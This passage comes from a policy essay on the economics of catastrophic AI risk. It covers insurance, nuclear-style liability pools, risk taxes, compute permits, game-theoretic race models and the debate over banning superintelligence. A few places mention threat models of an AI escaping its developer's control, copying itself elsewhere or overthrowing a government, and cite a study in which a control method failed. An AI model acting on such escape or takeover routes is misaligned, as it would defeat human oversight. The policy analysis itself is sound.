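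The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast. That benefit is more modest than the one in the trillion-dollar example, because a premium based on size doesn't fall when a company becomes more careful. Insurers could also require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do.

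A mutual would also judge risk less independently, since the AI companies would own it and lend it their engineers. Sharing each other's losses would give the companies a reason to be strict, but they might all make the same mistake.

### What insurers cover now

In late 2025, according to Trout, insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright infringement. Coverage for catastrophes was more limited, because policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures, and they capped the payout on any single claim.

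Since then, insurers have begun to pull back from covering smaller harms too. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for general business liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for such wording.

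A lawyer who handles insurance disputes said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that, by July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use ISO's AI exclusions. It isn't clear how many policies now contain these exclusions.

Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber insurance. General policies at first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then excluded the attacks and began selling separate cyber policies. If AI insurance follows the same path, insurers will eventually charge companies an explicit price for AI risk. But most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so an AI insurance market that develops by itself may never cover the harms that matter most.

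### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory and capped the industry's liability. It now works in layers, with figures here from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

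| Layer | Who pays | When they pay | Most available for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers, funded by premiums | Premiums every year | $500 million |
| Shared industry cover | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | After an accident | About $15 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | The same owners | If the first two layers aren't enough | About $0.8 billion |
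| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | After an accident | No fixed amount |

No accident has used up the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and they paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. Congress has extended the system to 2065.

Supporters say the Act reliably compensates victims who might otherwise be paid later or not at all. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects the industry from the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster. That accident involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

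Under the Act, companies pay very little in advance. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, roughly 0.2% of the cover, compared with the 6% to 10% that Trout expects for AI. The industry would pay most of the compensation after an accident, and owners would owe the same amount for each large reactor however carefully they ran it. The owner of a single reactor that caused a $16.3 billion disaster would pay about $166 million of the compensation, or 1%, though it would also lose its reactor.

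Trout would borrow other parts of the system for AI. The nuclear insurers' pool employs engineers who inspect power stations and raise the premium if they find problems. The Act also makes clear who is liable. Trout is less worried about a cap, arguing that a high one would barely make companies less careful, because they probably don't do much more to avoid a very large loss than a large one.

The critics' objection seems stronger for AI than for nuclear power. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, five frontier developers would each have to promise $3 billion, and the total would still cover only 1.5% of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Reactor safety has also never depended on insurance alone, because operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

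### Making rivals cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes shared industry cover without a fixed cap. If one developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, all the others would pay the rest. American states have similar arrangements for insurance companies, in which the others help to pay a bankrupt insurer's claims.

Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computation, model size and AI revenue. The companies would then have a reason to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. They might also form a mutual, and contributions to it would be the scheme's only payments before a disaster.

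One objection is that a developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. The law could instead make them contribute earlier, for instance once the cost passes a fixed amount, if the company's collapse would disrupt important safety work or hand its technology to someone less careful. In that case, the rivals' contribution could be a loan to the company.

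Friedman also points out that the same problem exists today, except that victims bear the unpaid loss. Shared liability would move that loss to the rest of the industry, which is better able to object.

Suppose the developer in the running example is one of five, each with $50 billion. Its four rivals would together expect to pay $0.4 billion a year towards its possible catastrophe. The precaution would halve this, saving the rivals $0.2 billion and the developer $0.05 billion. The total saving of $0.25 billion is less than the precaution's cost of $0.4 billion. The five developers would need $400 billion between them to break even, which is possible if the group includes companies as rich as Google's parent.

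The scheme would then depend on whether the rivals could reduce the danger. They might pay the developer to take the precaution or refuse to share tools with it, but they have no obvious power to inspect its systems or stop a training run. Friedman's suggested formula would also do a poor job of encouraging care. A company could lower its share by becoming smaller, but not by becoming safer, unless the formula included a measure of safety.

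### Paying everyone in advance

Ordinary insurance makes no sense for human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. An insurer could sell the policy very cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay. Nate Soares has proposed "apocalypse insurance" as an alternative. Under it, AI companies would immediately pay everyone they put at risk, in return for being allowed to take that risk.

Soares presents charging companies before harm occurs as a free-market idea. A company that keeps the profit if a gamble succeeds, while other people die if it fails, is taking something from them without paying. People accept small risks for money, so a fair payment could leave both sides better off. A company that couldn't afford the payment would have to stop taking the risk.

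The payments would be enormous unless the risk was tiny. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, at the official American value of $10 million a life. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. At a risk of one in 10,000, each person would get $1,000, and the total would still be $340 billion. Paying the rest of the world as well would cost far more.

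Soares doesn't claim to have worked out the details. A company might pay partly with a share of the wealth its AI later created, but Soares doubts that the company has the right to give away humanity's whole future. The company might also deserve credit for only a small part of that wealth, if a safer company would have built similar AI a little later. And it isn't clear how to compensate people who would never be born.

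Soares still calls for states to enforce an internationally coordinated shutdown of AI development, because no existing institution could assess the risk, bill the companies and make them pay. Governments, by contrast, have managed to cooperate on nuclear weapons. Soares isn't confident that government action would work either, and describes turning to it as a last resort after technical research had made too little progress. For someone who thinks the risk is large, charging companies for it would have nearly the same result as a shutdown, since no company could afford the premium.

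### A tax on the risk

A tax would not require anyone to find an insurer or pay billions of people. Trout suggests that a government could act as insurer of last resort for disasters too large for private insurers, and charge AI companies premiums according to their risk. For extinction the insurance itself would be meaningless, and the premium would simply be a Pigouvian tax. The formula is

tax = Δ*p* × *H*

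where Δ*p* is how much the activity raises the probability of catastrophe, and *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do. A developer that adds a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion of harm would owe $2 billion. Unlike damages after a catastrophe, this is an amount that a company with $50 billion can pay.

The difficulty is estimating Δ*p*. As with Weil's punitive damages, a tenfold disagreement about the probability means a tenfold disagreement about the amount, which can change what the developer does. The table assumes that everyone agrees the precaution would halve the risk.

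| Official estimate of the added risk | Tax without the precaution | Tax with it | Would the developer spend $0.4 billion on the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | No, because it saves only $0.1 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes, if the project is still worth running |

If the middle estimate is right, a charge based on the lowest one would lead the developer to skip a worthwhile precaution. A charge based on the highest one might stop a project that would earn the developer $5 billion and do $1 billion of expected harm. Specialists disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of ten, so both mistakes are quite likely.

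If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company could also argue that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk. A government that accepted this argument from every company would collect almost no tax, however dangerous their models were.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mention a scheme in which a developer deposits money and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. Nobody would have to estimate a probability to decide whether to return the money. The scheme's advantage over ordinary liability is that the money would certainly be there. But a company can't deposit more than it has, so for a trillion-dollar harm the incentive would be no stronger than under liability.

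### What could a government tax?

A government can't measure Δ*p* directly, so it would probably have to tax something roughly correlated with it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines several possible tax bases, or things a government could tax. Its examples mostly concern electricity prices and lost jobs, but the same bases could apply to catastrophic risk.

| Tax base | What the tax would reach | Main fault |
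|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the small pieces of text that models process | Customers' use of a model | It misses training, and companies could switch to models they run themselves |
| Purchases of computing power | Training and use | Large companies could build their own data centres to avoid it |
| Electricity and water in data centres | Training and use, including a company's own data centres | AI's share is hard to separate from other computing, and the work can move abroad |
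| Unusually high profits | The companies that gain most from AI | A careful company pays as much as a careless one with the same profit |
| Models above a certain size | The largest developers | Companies can restructure to stay just below the line |

Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may be appropriate for addressing the dangers of very large models. They acknowledge that such taxes don't put a price on any particular harm. The taxes would also miss a developer that took great risks while losing money.

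Computation is closer to the danger, but taxing it rewards companies for getting the same abilities from less computation. Bornstein and Bedi want this, because they aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. This is a particular problem for catastrophic risk, because a compute tax could push companies to become more efficient in the same way, and they would then pay less tax on models that were just as dangerous.

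A simple compute tax also doesn't reward precautions. A developer that spent $0.4 billion on halving the risk would pay the same tax, or more if its safety tests used computation. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks. This would help, but companies might learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger.

Taxes have practical advantages. Governments already know how to collect and audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority when other laws would need 60 votes in the Senate. The money could also pay for oversight. In the 2026 budget, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. Even the lowest tax in the example above would raise 20 times as much from one company. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing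 AI risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he models. A badly calibrated tax might therefore do more good by funding such work than by changing how developers behave.

### Should governments fix the price or the quantity?

A tax sets the price of computation and lets companies decide how much to use. With tradable permits, the government instead limits the total by issuing permits for a certain amount of computation. Companies that need more buy permits from companies that need less, so the price can change and the permits go to whoever values them most.

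The result depends on how the government hands out the permits. Bornstein and Bedi describe one method that gives each company permits for a fraction of its past use, so a company that used 100 units might get permits for 90. Another method gives permits in proportion to a company's output, which rewards efficiency but lets the total grow as the industry grows. That method would be unsuitable if the aim was to keep total computation below a dangerous level.

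Permit trading could also let one AI developer buy up the permits and train a single model far more capable than any other. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem, because it makes no difference which company uses a permit. A government worried about the largest model would need to limit each training run as well as the total.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when it is better to fix a price and when it is better to fix a quantity. The choice matters because governments don't know exactly how much companies will pay to continue. Suppose the value to developers of each extra unit of computation, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be 180 − *q* or 220 − *q*, where *q* is the number of units they already use. The government can charge $100 million a unit or limit the total to 100 units. The last two columns show how much society loses compared with the best possible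 amount of computation.

| How harm grows | Developers' demand | Units used with the tax | Units used with the limit | Loss with the tax | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million for every unit | Low | 80 | 100 | 0 | $0.2 billion |
| $100 million for every unit | High | 120 | 100 | 0 | $0.2 billion |
| None up to 100 units, then $1 billion for each unit | Low | 80 | 100 | $1.8 billion | 0 |
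| None up to 100 units, then $1 billion for each unit | High | 120 | 100 | $17.8 billion | 0 |

The tax is better when every unit of computation does the same harm, because developers use more only when it is worth more than the harm. But the limit is much safer if harm rises steeply past a threshold. The government could raise the tax to $120 million to ensure that developers never passed 100 units, but if demand turned out to be low, they would stop at 60 and give up $4 billion of harmless use.

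Weitzman's general formula for the average advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ² (*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

Here *b* is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises, *c* is how fast the value of each extra unit falls, and σ² measures the uncertainty about demand. If *b* is larger than *c*, the result is negative and the limit is better. In the first two rows, *b* is 0, *c* is 1 and σ² is 400, so the tax is better by $200 million. (The formula assumes that harm rises smoothly, so it doesn't apply exactly to a sudden threshold.)

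The size of a possible catastrophe is therefore not enough reason to favour a limit over a tax. If every unit of computation added the same 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, each unit would cause $100 million of expected harm, and a tax of that amount would work well. A tax would also work well for everyday harms such as fraud, which probably grow roughly in proportion to AI use.

A limit is safer if the danger jumps once a model passes some level of ability, for example because it could then escape its developer's control and copy itself elsewhere. For the limit to work, the government would also need to know roughly where that level was and be able to limit something that closely tracked ability. If the danger jumped at 70 units and the government set the limit at 100, the limit would fail too.

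Friedman warns that new designs may reach dangerous abilities at smaller scales, which would make a fixed threshold outdated. A limit on computation would therefore have to fall as methods improved, and so would the amount of computation at which a tax became prohibitive. If the tax turned out too low, a government could correct the mistake by raising it only if the harm in the meantime was reversible.

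## Do penalties still work on companies that are racing or overconfident?

Most of the examples so far involve only one developer. Competition changes the incentives, because a developer that holds back may lose the market to a rival and still suffer the same catastrophe if the rival causes it.

Suppose companies A and B can each deploy an AI system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system works, whoever deploys first gains $1 trillion and the other gets nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, and each counts its own loss, including the lives of its owners and staff, as equivalent to $10 trillion. (The figures are made up.)

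| What B will do | A's expected result if it deploys first | A's expected result if it holds back | Better for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | −$0.1 trillion | 0 | Hold back |
| Deploy if A doesn't | −$0.1 trillion | −$1 trillion | Deploy |

A would prefer that nobody deployed. But if it expects B to deploy, it faces the same 10% risk of catastrophe whether or not it deploys too. The only difference deploying makes for A is then a 90% chance of gaining $1 trillion.

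Now suppose the law makes the deployer pay a penalty *L* after a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *G* is the advantage of being first, A holds back only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

With these figures, *L* has to exceed $9 trillion. A company with $50 billion in assets would expect to lose only $5 billion, against an expected gain of $900 billion. A charge collected before deployment could be smaller, because the company would pay it whatever happened, but it would still have to exceed $900 billion.

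Penalties work much better for ordinary accidents. If being first is worth $100 million and the risk is again 10%, the penalty has to exceed $900 million, which a large developer could pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competing companies, which spend more on checking their AI agents as their liability rises, and close to nothing if they aren't liable for failures. So competition alone doesn't make penalties ineffective; the problem arises when the prize is enormous and the company that loses the race would also suffer the catastrophe.

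### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance researcher, develops a fuller version of this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two equally capable players, which could be countries, race to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, a failure ruins both, and spending more time on safety research makes failure less likely.

Let *V* be the value of AGI that works, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the harm a catastrophe does to each player, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and *S* the runner-up's share of the value. The expected results are:

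- First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Runner-up: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected harm, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If the runner-up gets nothing, each player will rush to deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

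If deploying costs $100 billion, a catastrophe costs each player $20 trillion, and the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, players rush once AGI is worth $111 billion, even though they expect a net loss unless it is worth at least $2.3 trillion. Doubling the harm to $40 trillion raises the break-even value to about $4.6 trillion but doesn't change the value at which players rush.

Tan concludes that warning shots alone won't stop the race. An accident may convince both players that a catastrophe would do more harm than they had thought, but that harm, *D*, cancels out however large it is. An accident could even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If A puts its own chance of failure at 10% and B's at 12%, A believes that going first prevents $400 billion of expected harm to itself. That is more than the cost of deploying, so A would go ahead even if AGI were worth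 nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and gives Elon Musk's founding of xAI as a real example.

The conclusion about warning shots is a little too strong, because an accident could also lower π, which doesn't cancel. If the accident convinced both players that the AGI was only 50% likely to be safe, they would rush at $200 billion instead of $111 billion. That is still far below the roughly $20 trillion at which deploying would then be worth the risk.

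Tan accepts that a warning shot would matter if it led governments to change what the players stood to gain or lose. Weil's scheme would do this because only the company responsible for the accident would pay the punitive damages.

### Could anyone pay double the cost of ruin?

A penalty that falls only on the deployer doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be 2*D*, twice the harm to each player, for players to deploy only when the two of them together could expect to benefit. It has to be this large because the deployer must account for its rival's ruin as well as its own. In the example the penalty is $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year, and it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

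Tan concedes that no company or government could put up that much. A smaller penalty still helps, but only slightly. With a $50 billion penalty, players would start to rush at $117 billion instead of $111 billion. The rule is more practical for disasters that society would survive. If the harm to each player were $100 billion, the penalty would be $200 billion. Even then, Tan warns, a company might consider that a reasonable price for total dominance.

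Tan wants companies to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. This differs from the formula, in which a company loses the money only if its AGI fails. Because forfeiture would be certain, the deposit could be smaller, at $4 trillion in the example. The scheme would also be closer to licensing than to liability, since someone would have to decide in advance which systems were safe enough.

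Another remedy is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. Combining Tan's two remedies in the same example gives these results:

| Runner-up's share of the prize | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $40 trillion |
| 25% | $19.5 trillion |
| 40% | $7.2 trillion |
| 48% | $0.64 trillion |
| 49% | None |

The penalty comes close to what a company could pay only if the split is nearly equal. The players would also have to trust the winner to hand over the money. If AGI brought the military dominance that Tan assumes, nobody could force the winner to share.

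### What if rivals can see each other stop?

The cancellation effect depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the other company does. In the two-company illustration, A needs no penalty to hold back if it is confident that B will hold back too. The table shows the penalty A needs if it is less sure.

| A's estimate of the chance that B holds back if A does | Penalty needed to make A hold back |
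|---|---|
| 0% | $9 trillion |
| 50% | $4 trillion |
| 80% | $1 trillion |
| 89% | $0.1 trillion |
| 90% or more | None |

A penalty that a company could pay therefore changes the decision only when the companies already almost trust each other. But if the same penalty applies to B, A has more reason to expect B to hold back, so the penalty may have a larger effect than the table shows.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. The firms race if the risk is low and slow to the pace of safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. More danger therefore restrains the firms, because a firm that pauses can expect its rival to notice and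 have its own reasons to stop.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. A firm that keeps a new model private for months can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more from cheating.

Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, but if it is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first.

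The heads of two leading developers have described much the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### Why more competitors make the race more dangerous

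Formal models of AI races go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works safely. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If no team knows how able anyone is, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

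or zero if μ is at least *en*. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is how much they mind losing to each other, and μ is how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If *e* and μ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If teams mind losing half as much, it falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams usually take more risks when they know each other's abilities. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding about openness, but the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond when a rival becomes more careful.

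*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

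Whether limiting companies' resources helps also depends on the critical size. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the danger when there are few companies, because they can do more safety work, but it increases the danger when the market is more crowded. A tax on computation could therefore increase the danger if it left a small number of developers with less to spend on safety.

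Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that other policies can sometimes help, including mergers between companies and a cautious government-backed project that competes with them. Companies can also help themselves if one convincingly commits to going slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too. This explains why a company might sincerely ask for rules that bind the whole industry while racing as hard as anyone.

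Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from companies ignoring harm to each other and how much comes from competing for the prize. Gan models three companies racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate of the real risk.

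| Change to the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Each company counts all the risk its research adds for the three of them | 33% |
| Being faster no longer helps a company win the prize | 12% |
| One speed limit for all three, chosen to maximise their joint profit | 6% |

The scenario in the second row is the closest to what liability could achieve. It would remove more than half of the risk, but the companies would still race for the prize. The scenario covers only the companies' own losses, so liability for harm to the public could reduce the risk further if the companies were able to pay. The prize is important here partly because Gan set its strength so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

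Competition can also make safety requirements less effective. If a rule made every company in the model spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, because the companies would respond by racing faster. Gan therefore does not expect the White House accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 to slow companies much. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or speed limits.

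### How much of this has anyone observed?

The cancellation effect and the double liability rule are mathematical results that follow if the rival will deploy regardless, both players suffer equally and the winner takes nearly everything. Tan has no data showing that AI companies are in this position, and no one has measured the critical market size. The claim that more competitors mean more danger has somewhat better theoretical support because it appears in several models with different assumptions, though it has exceptions even in theory.

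The winner-takes-all assumption doesn't fit today's market very well, because falling a few months behind hasn't put any of the leading American companies out of business. It could become more realistic if AI systems take over AI research and a small lead grows quickly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

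The setback works like a penalty on the winner, since it doesn't affect the opponent. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. People were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance, but they found the effects of the opponent's choices and of falling behind only by exploring the data afterwards. No group played without a risk of a setback, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty is better than none. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company with lawyers and a board. The experiment is modest evidence that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the penalty.

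### Companies that think they are safe

Penalties can fail even without a race, because a company responds to the risk it believes it is taking. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Under liability, the companies most eager to push ahead may be those that most underestimate their models' danger.

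Suppose the true chance of catastrophe from a model is 2%, and the company responsible would lose all of its $50 billion. The expected penalty is $1 billion, so a company that hopes to earn $500 million should hold back. But a company that puts the risk at 0.5% expects to lose only $250 million and goes ahead. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than $100 billion, which it doesn't have. If each developer has a 10% chance of being this optimistic, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead is 41%, assuming they misjudge the risk independently.

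Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want rules requiring every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk. A tax would also avoid the problem, because officials would set it using their own estimate of the risk. A $1 billion charge before release would stop the optimistic company in the example.

Defenders of liability usually reply that insurers can correct a company's optimism. Trout points out that founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, partly because of how investors finance start-ups. Insurers deal with catastrophes repeatedly and are wary of risks they can't measure, which helps protect them from the winner's curse. But the evidence about founders covers technology start-ups in general, and several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about catastrophe. Their overconfidence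 may lie more in believing that they are safer than their rivals.

In the example, $20 billion of cover would cost at least $400 million if the insurer correctly put the risk at 2%. The company also expects to lose $250 million from its own assets, which brings the total to at least $650 million, so the project is no longer worth it. But an overconfident company wouldn't choose to buy that much cover, which is why Trout thinks the law would have to require it.

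The winner's curse can also affect insurers. If several compete, the cheapest quote may come from the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that accepted the company's figure of 0.5% would charge about $100 million, and the project would go ahead. A single industry pool would avoid the winner's curse, though it could still be too optimistic.

Insurance also does little to slow the race. A $400 million premium won't deter a company that expects to gain $900 billion by deploying first. Insurance would stop that company only if cover were compulsory and insurers refused to provide it.

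## What is the case for prohibiting or capping development?

If a racing company will stop only when insurers refuse to cover it, a government could skip the insurers and forbid the project itself. The argument for doing so mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence could do harm that nobody can reverse.
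2. Nobody could pay for that harm.
3. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe.
4. A company may still expect to gain by building one.

Each premise counts against a different alternative to a ban. A government can't learn from its mistakes if the first one is irreversible. Liability and insurance are weak if nobody can pay for the damage, and a safety standard can require little if no safety method works. A company that expects to gain by taking the risk won't hold back voluntarily.

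### Do the premises hold?

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated most of these points in 2025 (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the call.

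Tegmark says that societies have usually made technology safer by learning from accidents. People died in cars, and governments later required seat belts and traffic lights. This approach fails when even one accident would be unacceptable, which is why private ownership of hydrogen bombs is banned rather than left to lawsuits after the harm is done. Tegmark thinks superintelligence belongs in the same class, because machines that could run their own mines and robot factories would no longer depend on people.

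Ball accepts that dangerous AI is physically possible but has seen no persuasive account of how it would cause extinction. Asked for the probability of such a catastrophe, Ball said about 0.01%, while Tegmark said over 90% if AI remained unregulated. Neither estimate is reliable. Ball later admitted inventing the 0.01% figure on the spot. Tegmark's is based partly on a paper that modelled one popular method of controlling superintelligence and found that it failed 92% of the time, even in the most optimistic scenario. That is the chance that one method fails once somebody has built a superintelligence, not the overall chance of disaster.

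Even Ball's figure would justify expensive precautions, because at $10 million a life, a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $8 trillion. But superintelligence might well be worth more than that, so the first premise supports a ban only for someone who thinks the danger is much more likely than Ball does.

Ball concedes the second premise, using the example of a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI model's help, but concludes that governments should act at other points in the chain of events leading to harm. For example, they could require companies that make DNA to order to check that a customer isn't ordering a pathogen. This is a good answer for dangers that pass through a laboratory, but it doesn't address an AI system that escapes and does its damage through computers.

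On the third premise, Ball argued that nobody can find a method for controlling superintelligence without building at least large parts of the system, though Ball didn't offer a method. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that work, and the group would then have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. The case for a ban depends on safety research on weaker models carrying over to stronger ones, and nobody knows how far it does.

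On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares partly reject the fourth premise. They agree that some country might gamble on superintelligence if it had a 95% chance of bringing that country great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But they think the real odds are so bad that nobody who understood them would go ahead. On this view, AI developers race because they misjudge the danger, and a ban would become easier to agree on as more people understood it. If the odds are closer to 95 to 5, countries would be tempted to cheat, and a ban would depend much more on enforcement.

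Malo Bourgon's evidence to the Canadian committee, on openparliament.ca, fits the fourth premise better. Bourgon pointed out that lawmakers can't easily regulate general-purpose AI one industry at a time, because the same model might help discover a drug, develop a dangerous compound and hack computers. That is a reason to hold developers liable for what they release, but Bourgon doesn't expect liability to remove the incentive to race for superintelligence.

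### Should companies have to prove safety first?

Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the companies. The law would list harms society won't accept, and a company would have to show independent experts that its model was unlikely enough to cause them. Scrutiny would range from almost none for translation software to a great deal for the most powerful general systems. Nuclear regulation already works somewhat like this, since a company must calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely before it can start building a reactor.

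Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Nobody needed to foresee that particular injury, because a general duty to test for side effects would have caught it. (Tegmark says the drug injured over 100,000 American babies. The real number was around 10,000 worldwide, with very few in the United States, because the FDA had not approved it. This makes the example better for Tegmark's argument.)

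Ball replies that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about an aircraft's parts, such as what metal is in a turbine blade, rather than for proof that the aircraft will never crash. Nobody yet has an equivalent list for a general AI system. Ball wants standards to grow out of experience, because standards written in advance tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. Tegmark fears that the relevant experience would come too late. Both seem right. Aircraft makers can estimate failure rates because aircraft have flown for many millions of hours, but an AI company has no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

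Ball also worries that a regulator with the power to refuse a model would use that power for other purposes, such as protecting jobs. Ball would worry much less about a narrower test. If the Supreme Court voted only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, Ball would expect today's kind of model to pass easily. Tegmark would be happy to begin by requiring only that a company make a good quantitative case that its model won't overthrow the US government.

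So they nearly agree on the test but still disagree about whether a law should require it. Ball expects companies to run a credible test voluntarily and not to release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Companies' patchy record on voluntary promises gives some reason to doubt this, and a company can test its model honestly and still misjudge it.

### Aguirre's caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, sets out a more detailed plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). Countries would prohibit any AI system that had used more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or that ran at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first cap limits, very roughly, how capable a model can become, and the second limits how much a system can process at once.

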